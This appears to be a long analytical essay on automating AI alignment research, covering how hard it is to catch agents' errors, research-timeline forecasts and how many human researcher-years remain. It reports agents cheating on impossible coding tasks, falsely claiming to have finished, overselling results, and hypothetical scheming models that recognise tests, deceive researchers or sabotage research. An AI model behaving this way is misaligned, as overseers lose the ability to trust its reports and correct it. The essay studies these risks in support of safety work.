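Current agents do not always report their work honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents overselling their work and playing down problems in ordinary use, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people still catch many of these errors fairly easily. The examples are therefore weak evidence about errors that people would miss.

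### Why an agent's errors may be harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that AI errors will be harder to spot than human ones:

- Developers train agents to produce research that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones the judges miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not make or think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
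- Copies of one model share their training, so they tend to make the same errors.
- Agents produce far more research than people do, which makes it harder to trace how the results depend on each other.
- A method for aligning systems much more capable than people may rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

These are arguments about what is likely, and Bowkis and colleagues did not measure error rates in human or AI research. Some of the reasons also apply to human researchers, who want reviewers to approve of their work but are not trained on millions of verdicts.

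Training an agent on reviewers' approval can raise the share of its errors that they miss without raising the number. Suppose a set of draft papers contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80 and miss 20. Developers train the agent on the reviewers' verdicts, and it stops making 70 of the 80 errors they catch. The next set of drafts contains 30 errors, and reviewers miss 20 of them, which is two-thirds instead of a fifth. The number missed is unchanged, so the published research is no worse than before. But reviewers who used to find 80 errors now find ten, and may conclude that hardly any are left. The research gets worse only if training also teaches the agent new errors that reviewers miss, which Bowkis and colleagues think could happen.

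An error that all copies of a model share can be easier to correct, but only if somebody finds it. A single change to the model or its instructions can then remove it from every agent's work, while a mistaken belief among human researchers may take years to die out.

### What ten papers with a shared assumption are worth

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten assume the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do, so if the theory is wrong, all ten may mislead in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues do not quantify this problem.

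Suppose researchers start out thinking that the model is as likely to be scheming as harmless. Each experiment gives a reassuring result 80% of the time if the model is harmless and 40% of the time if it is scheming. One reassuring result therefore doubles the odds that the model is harmless. Ten independent ones raise the odds to 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that in this case a scheming model would pass each experiment as often as a harmless one. Ten reassuring results then multiply the odds by only

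0.8^10 / (0.9 × 0.4^10 + 0.1 × 0.8^10) ≈ 9.9

The probability of scheming is now 9.2%, more than 90 times what it would be if the ten results were independent. Between three and four independent results would have been as informative as these ten.

| Evidence | Probability of scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten independent results | 0.1% |
| Ten results that share the theory | 9.2% |
| The same ten, plus 100 more that share the theory | 9.1% |
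| The same ten, plus one that does not depend on the theory | 4.8% |
| The same ten, after a check cuts the chance that the theory is wrong to 1% | 1.1% |

Another paper that depends on the same theory adds almost nothing, even if an excellent researcher writes it. A paper that does not depend on the theory roughly halves the risk that the researchers should report, and a good test of the theory itself cuts that risk by almost 90%. A person or an AI agent could do this work once somebody has noticed that the ten papers share an assumption.

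The hard part is noticing how papers depend on each other. Two papers that use the same interpretability technique are obviously related, but other connections may be unknown, and a group of papers can be interdependent even when no two of them seem linked. Human researchers also share assumptions, especially in a field where many people learned from the same few mentors.

An assessor could avoid some of the difficulty by relying on a few key papers, but if an agent selects them, people have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could instead occasionally design a few new experiments that capture what a large body of research has found. This would leave people with less to check, but so far it is only a proposal.

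### Feedback that is safe to use

Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, explains the lack of safe feedback as a trade-off between safety and direct evidence. A drug trial on patients gives direct evidence, but a patient may die if the drug fails. An experiment in a petri dish is safe, but its result may not hold in patients. Capabilities researchers have options in between. They can train an agent to trade with virtual money, then with real money, and then to raise the value of a company. The risk rises at each step, but the company can survive some failures and learn from them.

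Alignment researchers cannot release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the training. Asking people whether a piece of research looks good is safer, but their judgement may be wrong. Griffin therefore thinks that automated alignment research could fall behind automated capabilities research even if the alignment problem is solvable.

How serious this is depends on how much researchers can learn about more capable models by studying today's. One reader of Griffin's note was hopeful because AI progress has been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between successive models. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a method that works on one will probably work on the next. But at some point, even a small increase in capability may enable a model to recognise tests and deceive the researchers running them, which could make earlier results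 misleading.

Another reader pointed out that people also find alignment research difficult without a measurable goal, so evidence that agents do a task badly is not by itself a reason to hire people to do it. People add most where their judgement is better than the agents', or at least where they make different mistakes.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make agents more reliable on these tasks. The first is to train them on a similar task with known answers and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become better at designing new ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn from bad examples.

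The other approach is scalable oversight, in which people judge smaller parts of a problem. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, a person might have to judge only one disputed step. Some parts will still be hard to judge, and existing methods have no good way to recombine parts whose errors are related.

### A forecast for four kinds of work

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, turned similar considerations into a forecast and advice on funding. He expects AI to take over a task sooner if people can verify the result cheaply, if the task is well specified, and if feedback arrives quickly. It also helps if there is plenty of training data and the task draws on few fields of knowledge. He divides alignment research into four categories:

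| Category | Example | Forecast in March 2026 | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified technical execution | Run a set of benchmarks on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months | Stop funding people mainly for this |
| Open-ended technical work | Adapt a known technique to a new setting | Rapid progress, with tasks of about a week feasible by mid-2027 | Fund |
| Turning vague concerns into precise questions | Define "deceptive alignment" well enough to test for it | About a twofold gain with AI as a sparring partner, and no step change within 18 months | Fund |
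| Strategic judgement | Decide which threats the field should study | Probably the last to be automated | Concentrate on this within his own team |

Africa argues that as execution becomes cheap, choosing the right research direction becomes more valuable. He would move money from implementation to senior researchers with good taste and tools that let them direct many agents. He has little confidence in the part of this advice that calls for hiring large numbers of such researchers.

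The forecast for execution has held up fairly well so far, although the 12 months are not over. Kirgis's agents did all their own engineering, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's researchers still had to intervene too often for "almost fully automated" to be accurate.

Some open-ended work has moved faster than Africa expected. He tentatively predicted that well-specified mathematics would lag 6 to 12 months behind experimental machine learning, and cited a best score of 37.5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. In September, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier. A program can check the answers to these problems. Agents have also done much better on open-ended alignment problems that have a score than on Kirgis's questions, which had no score. Whether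 a problem has a score seems to predict automation better than how open-ended it is.

His prediction of week-long tasks is harder to test. He based it on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In May METR said its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Evidence for Africa's forecast is much thinner in the other two categories, which are the kinds of work he most wants people to do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* distinguishes its own tasks, which have benchmarks, from hard-to-supervise ones, so its agents' success does not contradict him. His forecast is consistent with newer models' falling scores on Anthropic's TASTE benchmark and with Kirgis's agents abandoning promising ideas, but neither result tests whether AI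 can turn a vague concern into a precise question. Africa called the quantitative evidence on this "thin" and asked readers to suggest a benchmark.

His advice also partly reflects his own team's needs. The team said that in three of its five research agendas it had not found the right precise questions. Other teams may be short of something else, and Africa reports that Greenblatt considers smart people who can execute projects a key bottleneck. Funders will still pay for execution by buying computing power and agents. If they stop paying juniors to do it, the field will need another way to train supervisors.

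Africa, Griffin, and Bowkis and colleagues reach similar conclusions, but not independently. Griffin contributed substantially to the AISI paper, and Africa reviewed it. Their agreement should therefore count for less than agreement among three independent sources.

### The case that much of the work can be checked

In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is more hopeful. He classifies research by how people can judge the results. For some research, the main test is whether a number has gone up. In what he calls normal science, people also ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether an explanation fits the data, and what the explanation predicts. They have a fairly good record of answering such questions because they can run another experiment or check the mathematics.

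In conceptual research, people have neither option by the time they need an answer, so they can only think and argue. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy and predictions about the long-term future, where progress has been much less clear. Whether research counts as conceptual depends on the available tests, not on the kind of thinking involved. Einstein's work on relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could test it.

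Much alignment research looks to him like normal science. For example, researchers have found that training a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning can hide its cheating without stopping it. Others can test explanations of this with further experiments. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, because they can inspect and alter everything inside a model and repeat an experiment at the speed of a computer.

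Carlsmith's second step is to use a large supply of automated experiments to find better ways of judging conceptual work. He suggests several such experiments:

- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.
- Insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, and see whether AI assistance helps people who had missed the mistakes to find them.
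- Train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, to learn how far to trust it on problems they cannot check.

If this works, people will be able to automate research on the conceptual problems without solving them first. Carlsmith compares this to building an AI that can do physics, whose developers may not need to do much physics themselves. He is cautiously optimistic that building an automated researcher as good as the best human experts does not require any major untestable advance.

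Bowkis and colleagues would object that people can draw a wrong conclusion about a future system from a sound experiment. Carlsmith partly agrees. He writes that a safety case is partly a conceptual project, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence. They disagree mainly about how much conceptual work there is, and whether methods that succeed in fields with known answers will succeed in fields without them.

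His proposed experiments can also miss some kinds of mistake. If people insert the mistakes, the experiment covers only the kinds they think of, and an agent's mistakes may be different. Omissions are even harder to detect. A person can usually check whether a flaw that an agent points out in a paper is real, but has nothing specific to check when the agent reports that the paper has no flaws.

Sabotage would make all of this harder. Carlsmith notes that physicists and biologists built their good record without having to guard much against colleagues trying to mislead them. If AI agents might be scheming, he trusts their experiments much more than their conceptual work.

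### Leike's optimism, and its limits

Leike reached a similar position in his January 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved*, where he also says that the problem increasingly looks solvable. In automated audits, the models that Anthropic released late in 2025 misbehaved much less than those from May. Simple changes to training often made a large difference. After Anthropic added some new training data, one form of misbehaviour by agents fell to almost zero and stayed there.

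His plan was still for people to build a trustworthy automated researcher rather than align a superintelligence themselves. He expected that they could follow its work because it would be in their own field, and he thought such a model was close. By then Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the transcript reading.

Leike admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although it devoted its scalable oversight research to them for much of 2025. He does not think this has to stop automation, because researchers can create a score for many problems, and agents can make up for poor taste by running many experiments and then repeating those with the most interesting results. He adds that his team spends only a very small fraction of its research time on decisions about taste.

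However, the time a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance. In the experiment on ten known failures, the choice of benchmark determined whether the agents' methods worked anywhere else. Repeating an experiment guards against chance results but not against a shared false assumption. In the example of the ten papers, repetition would only add results that depend on the same theory.

A reader of Leike's essay objected that science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that this works less well if one model does most of the research. The reader added that research involves fuzzy judgements throughout, so people cannot check only the fuzzy tasks. People could still correct repeated errors as long as they review the important results themselves, but this again depends on how much they can review.

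The improvement in audits also concerns misbehaviour that people can still recognise. Leike writes that many current methods will no longer work in the same way once people cannot recognise it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a note for Anthropic's staff, makes this its main objection. It agrees that most current models are fairly well aligned, but argues that people have so far met only the easy kind of misalignment, which they could verify.

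The essay also reports an informal poll from around November 2025, in which Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up 10% to 25% of their headcount to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If that was the most they would give up, they thought the tools made each person about 1.11 to 1.33 times as productive (1/0.9 and 1/0.75). The gain would be smaller if they were thinking of giving up their least productive staff. Both figures are far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported four months later. Better tools may explain part of the difference, but managers may also have been reluctant to give up colleagues, even hypothetically.

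Extra labour can still be useful if optimists about alignment are right. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Greenblatt's view that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". If he is right, more effort would reduce risk a lot because the problem is tractable. But the effort he has in mind includes international coordination as well as investment in safety work, so we cannot infer from his view how much one more researcher would add.

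### Whom to hire, and whether more reviewers would help

These arguments support hiring people for particular kinds of work more than hiring in general. Agents are already replacing people who run experiments that others have specified and, where a trusted benchmark exists, people who propose the next variation on a known method. Agents also increase the value of people who can design a test for a vague concern, find the assumption behind a set of results, or judge what an experiment on a small model implies about a large one. As with independent lines of research, newcomers whose assumptions differ from the field's may add most, if they learn enough about AI models to make useful criticisms.

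Experienced researchers can also help train the agents. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work and few experts who can give feedback. An expert who carefully records why one research proposal is better than another therefore produces scarce data. If the data work as intended, agents will later need less of that expert's help, so people in this role start as complements to the agents and later become substitutes for them.

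How much reviewers help with errors that are hard to spot depends on whether they all miss the same ones. Suppose each reviewer catches, on average, half of the errors in a paper. In one case, every reviewer has an independent 50% chance of catching each error. In the other, a fifth of the errors are invisible to all reviewers, and each reviewer has a 62.5% chance of catching each of the rest.

| Reviewers | Errors missed if chances are separate | Errors missed if a fifth are invisible to all |
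|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 4 | 6% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 20% |

When reviewers share blind spots, the second still catches another 19% of the errors, but the fifth catches only 1%. If the fifth instead used a different method that revealed a quarter of the errors invisible to the others, that reviewer would catch another 5%, even without finding any of the ordinary errors. More reviewers would therefore help a good deal where results now get one hurried reading or none, as with much of the AI-written code described earlier. Beyond that, reviewers who work differently would help more.

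Changing what reviewers look at may also help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing only the finished output, and need to supervise the work as it happens. That would take more human time for each project. Another reader of Griffin's note described a risk in dividing the review among specialists. One expert could vouch for the mathematics and others for the engineering, but somebody still has to understand how the whole argument fits together. The officials and funders who choose that person may not be able to tell whether they have chosen well.

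Nobody knows what share of errors in AI-produced alignment research is invisible to human reviewers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most studies of oversight are either theoretical or use artificial checking tasks. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with help from agents. Varying the number of reviewers and their fields would give a direct estimate of what one more reviewer adds, at least for errors an agent hides on purpose.

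## How much work people can still do before AI takes over, and when it counts most

An additional researcher of any kind is useful only while people still do a substantial part of the research. Someone who starts training in 2027 may barely finish in time if AI takes over in 2028, but has most of a career ahead if that happens in the 2040s.

### Forecasts of the milestones

In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He thinks the milestone is as likely as not to arrive by his median date. An automated coder is an AI system good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median from early 2032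 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

In August the AI Futures Project published a simple formula that shows where such dates come from:

u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) · 2^(t/T)

Here u is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and u₀ is its present value. The quantity u − 1 doubles every T months. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. On these estimates, u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028 for the automated coder.

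The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If the present uplift is only 1.2, the date is a year later, in May 2029. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the date is earlier, in November 2027. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, thought its full model was overconfident. He lowered his probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

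In November the group shortened its forecasts considerably, mainly because of a METR report based on 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. In its August risk report, Anthropic had written that it did not believe its AI yet sped up research enough to make two years of progress in one.

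Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their methods gave different dates for the superhuman researcher:

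| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate for November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of the recent trend in AI research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of the trend in productivity gain per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extension of the trend in how much of its research Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
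| Extension of the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement offers only limited reassurance, because most of the data concern a single company. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive, the AI Futures model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The model may have forecast progress that was too slow, METR's estimate may be too high, or both may be partly true. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning about how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

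One figure that did become public was almost certainly too high. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Under Greenblatt's rough formula, research would be 3.9 times as fast if everyone had that gain. Lifland and colleagues estimate the speed-up from AI at 1.7 times.

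Other forecasters read the same report differently. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

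These forecasts also change quickly. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Four months later, the group brought its dates forward by about a year and a half. Lifland's median for a superhuman researcher then moved from around 2030 to 2027 within three months. A student who began a two-year alignment course because of one of these forecasts would probably see several others before finishing.

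The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May, before METR's investigation. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predictions, expected it in 2047.

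### Why none of these is the date of the handover

Much of the gap between the two groups comes from their forecasting different things. Under the Institute's definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI systems could take over alignment research while still worse than good lawyers or therapists at their jobs, so the handover could come long before the panel's date for AGI.

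An automated coder could arrive long before the handover. It would take over the programming part of an alignment researcher's job, but people would still choose the questions and interpret the results. The time between the two could be long because AI does far better on programming tasks whose results a machine can easily check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. It limits this prediction to tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas.

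The definition of a superhuman AI researcher compares AI systems working alone with people working alone, so reaching that milestone need not mean the handover is close. A company could prefer the AI systems to people and still make much more progress with both. If people catch errors that the systems miss, the marginal return to human work could even rise after the milestone. METR found that most of the present speed-up at Anthropic comes from people using AI as a research assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

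The definition also concerns AI research in general, most of which aims at capabilities that companies can measure. Bowkis and colleagues argue that many alignment tasks have no such measure. Lifland and colleagues themselves say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher. A company might therefore hand over its alignment research before anyone knows whether the agents' work is sound, either because the agents seem good enough or because it cannot keep up otherwise. Companies partly choose the date of this handover, and the forecasts do not predict it.

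The AI Futures forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. In September, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump did not. An agreed slowdown would give people more time to work on alignment, which may matter more than adding researchers.

### How many researcher-years remain

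If McAleese's count of about 600 technical staff in 2025 grows by 21% a year, it will reach 726 in 2026, 878 in 2027 and 1,063 in 2028. From January 2027, that adds up to about 1,400 researcher-years by mid-2028 and 8,900 by the end of 2032. These totals cover all technical AI safety, so the number for alignment alone is smaller. The calculation also uses a single handover date, although in practice AI will take over different tasks at different times.

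How much work faster recruitment adds depends heavily on when AI takes over. The table below assumes that twice as many people join from 2027 onwards, with the extra recruits each year equal to the growth already expected (152 people in 2027, 184 in 2028, and so on). All of them start on 1 January of their year. The last column also assumes that they produce nothing during a year of training.

| Date of handover | Expected researcher-years | Added if recruits need no training | Added if recruits train for a year |
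|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 880 | 150 (17%) | 0 |
| Mid-2028 | 1,400 | 320 (23%) | 76 (5%) |
| Mid-2030 | 4,000 | 1,500 (37%) | 770 (19%) |
| End of 2032 | 8,900 | 4,600 (51%) | 3,000 (34%) |

With a handover in mid-2028, doubling recruitment therefore adds only 5% to the work people do. Even this overstates the gain, because experienced researchers have to train the newcomers. If each trainee takes up a fifth of a supervisor's time, as in the earlier example, supervisors lose about 49 researcher-years before mid-2028 and the net gain falls to 27 researcher-years. If the handover comes at the end of 2027, the field does less research than it would have without the extra recruits.

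Diminishing returns make the gain in progress smaller than the gain in labour. At λ = 0.4, a third more labour produces about 12% more progress.

Whom to recruit also depends on when AI takes over the work. An experienced researcher who moves into alignment in January 2027 and is useful at once contributes 0.11% of all the human work done before mid-2028, but only 0.07% of the work done before the end of 2032, because the field is smaller in the early years and one person makes up a larger part of it. A beginner who needs a year of training contributes 0.04% by mid-2028 and 0.06% by the end of 2032. The earlier someone expects the handover, the more reason they have to recruit experienced people from neighbouring fields rather than pay to train beginners.

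If the handover is equally likely to come in mid-2028, mid-2030 or at the end of 2032, doubling recruitment adds an average of about 1,300 researcher-years, and 78% of that comes from the 2032 date. So the case for training beginners requires only a reasonable chance that AI will develop slowly, and the disagreement among forecasters suggests that there is one.

When the handover is close, delaying it has a much larger effect than recruitment. Postponing it from mid-2028 to mid-2029 adds about 1,200 researcher-years, 15 times what doubling recruitment adds by mid-2028. Those years would also be more productive, because researchers could study more capable models and use better tools. An alignment researcher whose evidence persuaded a company to wait a month would add about 90 researcher-years, though the comparison does not cover how to bring about a delay.

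### The price of an agent-year

A person who works full-time puts in about 2,000 hours a year. Anthropic's agents cost $22 an hour in the weak-to-strong experiment, so 2,000 agent-hours cost $44,000. Chen and colleagues paid their human participants $150 an hour, and at that rate 2,000 hours of human work costs $300,000. An agent can run around the clock, so it finishes 2,000 hours of work in 12 weeks, and nine agents finish the same amount in a little over nine days.

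At this price, buying one agent-hour for every hour the whole technical field will work between January 2027 and mid-2028 would cost about $62 million, less than 4% of what the largest funders expected to give in 2026. If agent-hours could replace human hours one for one, paying for another human researcher would make no sense.

But the $22 covers only the computing agents needed to experiment on small models, on a problem people had already prepared. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* points out that people also have to adapt benchmarks to each model, because the tasks become too easy as models improve. An agent-year therefore also requires human work, which the hourly price leaves out and which people must repeat for every new generation of models.

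Extra hours also help agents less than people once the agents have found the improvements their score can reward. In Chen and colleagues' run on a larger model, the last 80 hours produced no improvement. A human researcher at that point would probably switch to a different question.

An agent can also get more done in an hour than a researcher. If Redwood Research is right about software, one agent could finish in days a program that would take an engineer years. The number of agent-hours equal to a researcher-year therefore depends on the task. On a task with a reliable automatic test, 2,000 agent-hours may replace several people, but they may replace nobody in working out whether that test measures alignment.

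### When a researcher-year is worth most

The value of a researcher-year also depends on when it happens. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord described five effects that make labour more valuable at one time than another. He counted AI among existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Median forecasts at the time put roughly human-level AI in 2040 or 2050, so he assumed that 25 to 35 years remained.

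One effect, which Ord calls nearsightedness, favours waiting because people see distant problems less clearly than close ones. Someone who works on a threat decades ahead may choose the wrong threat or the wrong approach, solve something that others would have solved anyway, or do by hand what later tools will make easy. Ord thought these losses could plausibly make specific early research less than a tenth as valuable, in expectation, as the same research done later.

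Some of these losses are now much smaller. In 2014 nobody knew what kind of system to align, whereas today's researchers can experiment on language models that may closely resemble the ones they worry about. But researchers now run a greater risk of doing by hand what later tools will make easy. If someone spends 2027 looking for a better way to reduce sycophancy, AI agents in 2028 may find one within two days. Waiting for the agents would do little harm, provided that nobody needs the method sooner. It would do a lot of harm if the work has to exist before the handover, as with a way to tell whether an automated researcher's results are sound.

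The other four effects favour starting early. One of them is course setting, and Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it should be building up labour with more general uses. The sooner it changes course, the more it gains, even when little time remains. If a tenth of the 878 people expected in 2027 are working on an approach that cannot succeed, showing this in January 2027 instead of January 2028 frees 88 researcher-years, and one good critic might be able to do it. Doubling recruitment adds fewer researcher-years than that by mid-2028.

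Self-improvement, which includes education and better organisation, is worthwhile only if people have enough time left to use it. A researcher who starts six months of training in January 2027 gives up half a researcher-year. If the training raises their output by half, they make up the loss by mid-2028. If AI takes over the research at the end of 2032, the training produces a net gain of more than two researcher-years. Learning to direct AI agents may be an exception, because it can make up for the time spent on it within weeks.

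Ord uses "growth" to mean using labour now to obtain more labour later. He thought an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later, which was reasonable with 25 years to go. But if a researcher spends the first half of 2027 finding recruits, who then train for a year, the recruits become useful in mid-2028. That is too late under the earliest forecasts, but if the handover comes at the end of 2032, each recruit has four and a half years left to work.

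Serial depth is a reason to start early on work whose steps must be done in sequence. Soares made a similar argument about alignment. Ord was least certain of this effect because it was unclear how far ahead such work must begin, and the business examples he knew suggested a couple of years at most. A two-year project that starts in January 2027 would still be unfinished if the handover came in mid-2028. Agents can shorten some steps, such as writing code, but a project that needs three large training runs in sequence still has to wait for all of them.

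Ord concluded that people should spend the decade to 2024 mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, then move towards research on specific risks. By that schedule, it is now time for direct research, and the AI Futures forecasts strengthen the case for it, with course setting as the main exception. If the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right, more than 20 years remain, and his advice to build up people and skills still largely applies.

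He also thought that resources with many uses, such as money and influence, suffer least from nearsightedness, because people can direct them to whatever turns out to matter. A funder who is unsure whether people or agents will be scarcer in 2028 can save some money and buy what is needed then. But a company with the best agents may not sell enough access to them, or may not sell any to outsiders.

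### A critical period of six to 12 months

Some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a short period just before AI becomes too powerful to control. During this period, AI systems would be capable enough to do excellent research but not yet to pose a serious danger. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that this period is usually claimed to last six to 12 months.

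The claim is easy to believe in terms of hours. AI systems would have to do the work of 2,800 full-time researchers for six months to match the human work expected between January 2027 and mid-2028. That would cost the same $62 million as before at $22 an hour, which a large AI company could afford many times over.

If the claim is right, ordinary research done before the period adds little to the total and is useful mainly for making the period go better. People could use the time beforehand to prepare well-defined problems, build tests, and work out how to check what the agents produce. In the earlier example, two researchers took two months to build a good test. A pair who work on tests from January 2027 to mid-2028 would have nine ready when the period begins, whereas a pair who start then would have only three after six months, and the agents would be idle for much of that time.

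*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that structural barriers are the main limit on alignment research, and that automated alignment research will be useful only if people build the institutional capacity for it. According to the paper, the claim mistakenly assumes that a lack of capability limits alignment research. If that were so, better models would speed up alignment as fast as they increased the danger.

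How much this matters depends on how much human attention the agents' work needs. If a person can check ten agent-hours in an hour, checking 1,400 researcher-years' worth of agent work would take 280 people six months. The field could manage this, as it should have about 1,060 technical staff in 2028. If a person can check only two agent-hours in an hour, the same work would take 1,400 people six months, which is more people than the field would have. Checking would occupy all of the field's technical staff at about 2.6 agent-hours per human hour. In August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 hours per hour of human labour, but the company does not claim that its staff checked all of that work carefully.

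Besides reviewers, institutions need someone with the authority to stop a training run when the evidence is bad, and a procedure for settling disagreements about that evidence. Outsiders may also need access to unreleased models. The paper argues persuasively that an organisation can take years to set up such arrangements, and that AI systems can't make its managers and a government trust one another sooner.

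But the argument about institutions does not show that intelligence no longer matters. Kirgis's agents had enough money and computing power and still abandoned good ideas too early. METR "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks" to further progress on capabilities at Anthropic, which suggests that institutions can adapt quickly when they have a clear measure of progress and a strong commercial reason. Alignment research often lacks both, so the same company might reach the critical period on schedule and then use it badly.

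A short period also limits how often researchers can correct a mistake. If testing an idea properly means training a large model for three months, they get two attempts in six months and four in a year, however many agents they have. 80,000 Hours points out that when each model helps build the next one sooner, researchers have less time to verify each one. If someone can show before the period begins that an idea will fail, researchers can use that attempt to test a different idea.

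### Whether companies would use their AI for alignment

AI agents will do alignment research during the critical period only if somebody assigns them to it. The companies that own the best agents can also use them to improve their products or to build the next model before a competitor does. Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, separates this problem from whether the research can be automated safely. He asks "can you do enough of it?" once safe automation is possible.

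Keeping alignment's present share of research labour might be enough for it to keep pace with capabilities. Suppose a company gives alignment 5% of its research labour and keeps that share as AI multiplies the total by ten. By Greenblatt's formula, capabilities research becomes 3.5 times as fast. If alignment research depends less on computing power, with an illustrative exponent on labour of 0.8 instead of 0.55, it becomes 6.3 times as fast. But interpretability on large models needs a great deal of computing power, and if people must also check the results by hand, alignment's exponent could be lower than that of capabilities.

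By the same formula, raising the share from 5% to 10% would slow capabilities research by only about 3%, while doubling the labour available for alignment. For λ between 0.4 and 0.7, this would produce 32% to 62% more alignment progress. A company in a close race may still refuse to slow down by 3%, particularly if it expects its competitors not to.

Companies will fund some of this work for commercial reasons. Customers will not trust an agent with their email if attackers can take control of it through prompt injection, so companies have good reason to work on that problem. They have less reason to look for a form of scheming that no customer has noticed and that may appear only in a later model. Carlsmith takes some comfort in the fact that other sciences also need ways to evaluate work that is hard to check, because companies will want to sell AI for those sciences and will invest in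 finding such methods. But he warns that in an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, the methods may arrive too late, after much of the time for alignment research has gone.

Past promises are not a reliable guide to what the companies will do. OpenAI reportedly never delivered the computing power it had pledged to its Superalignment team, although it has since moved more of its staff to safety and alignment. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic plans to monitor everything that happens in its AI development and make its AI harder to steal by the time AI doubles the pace of its research. Both measures are useful, but neither commits the company to use a given share of its agents for alignment.

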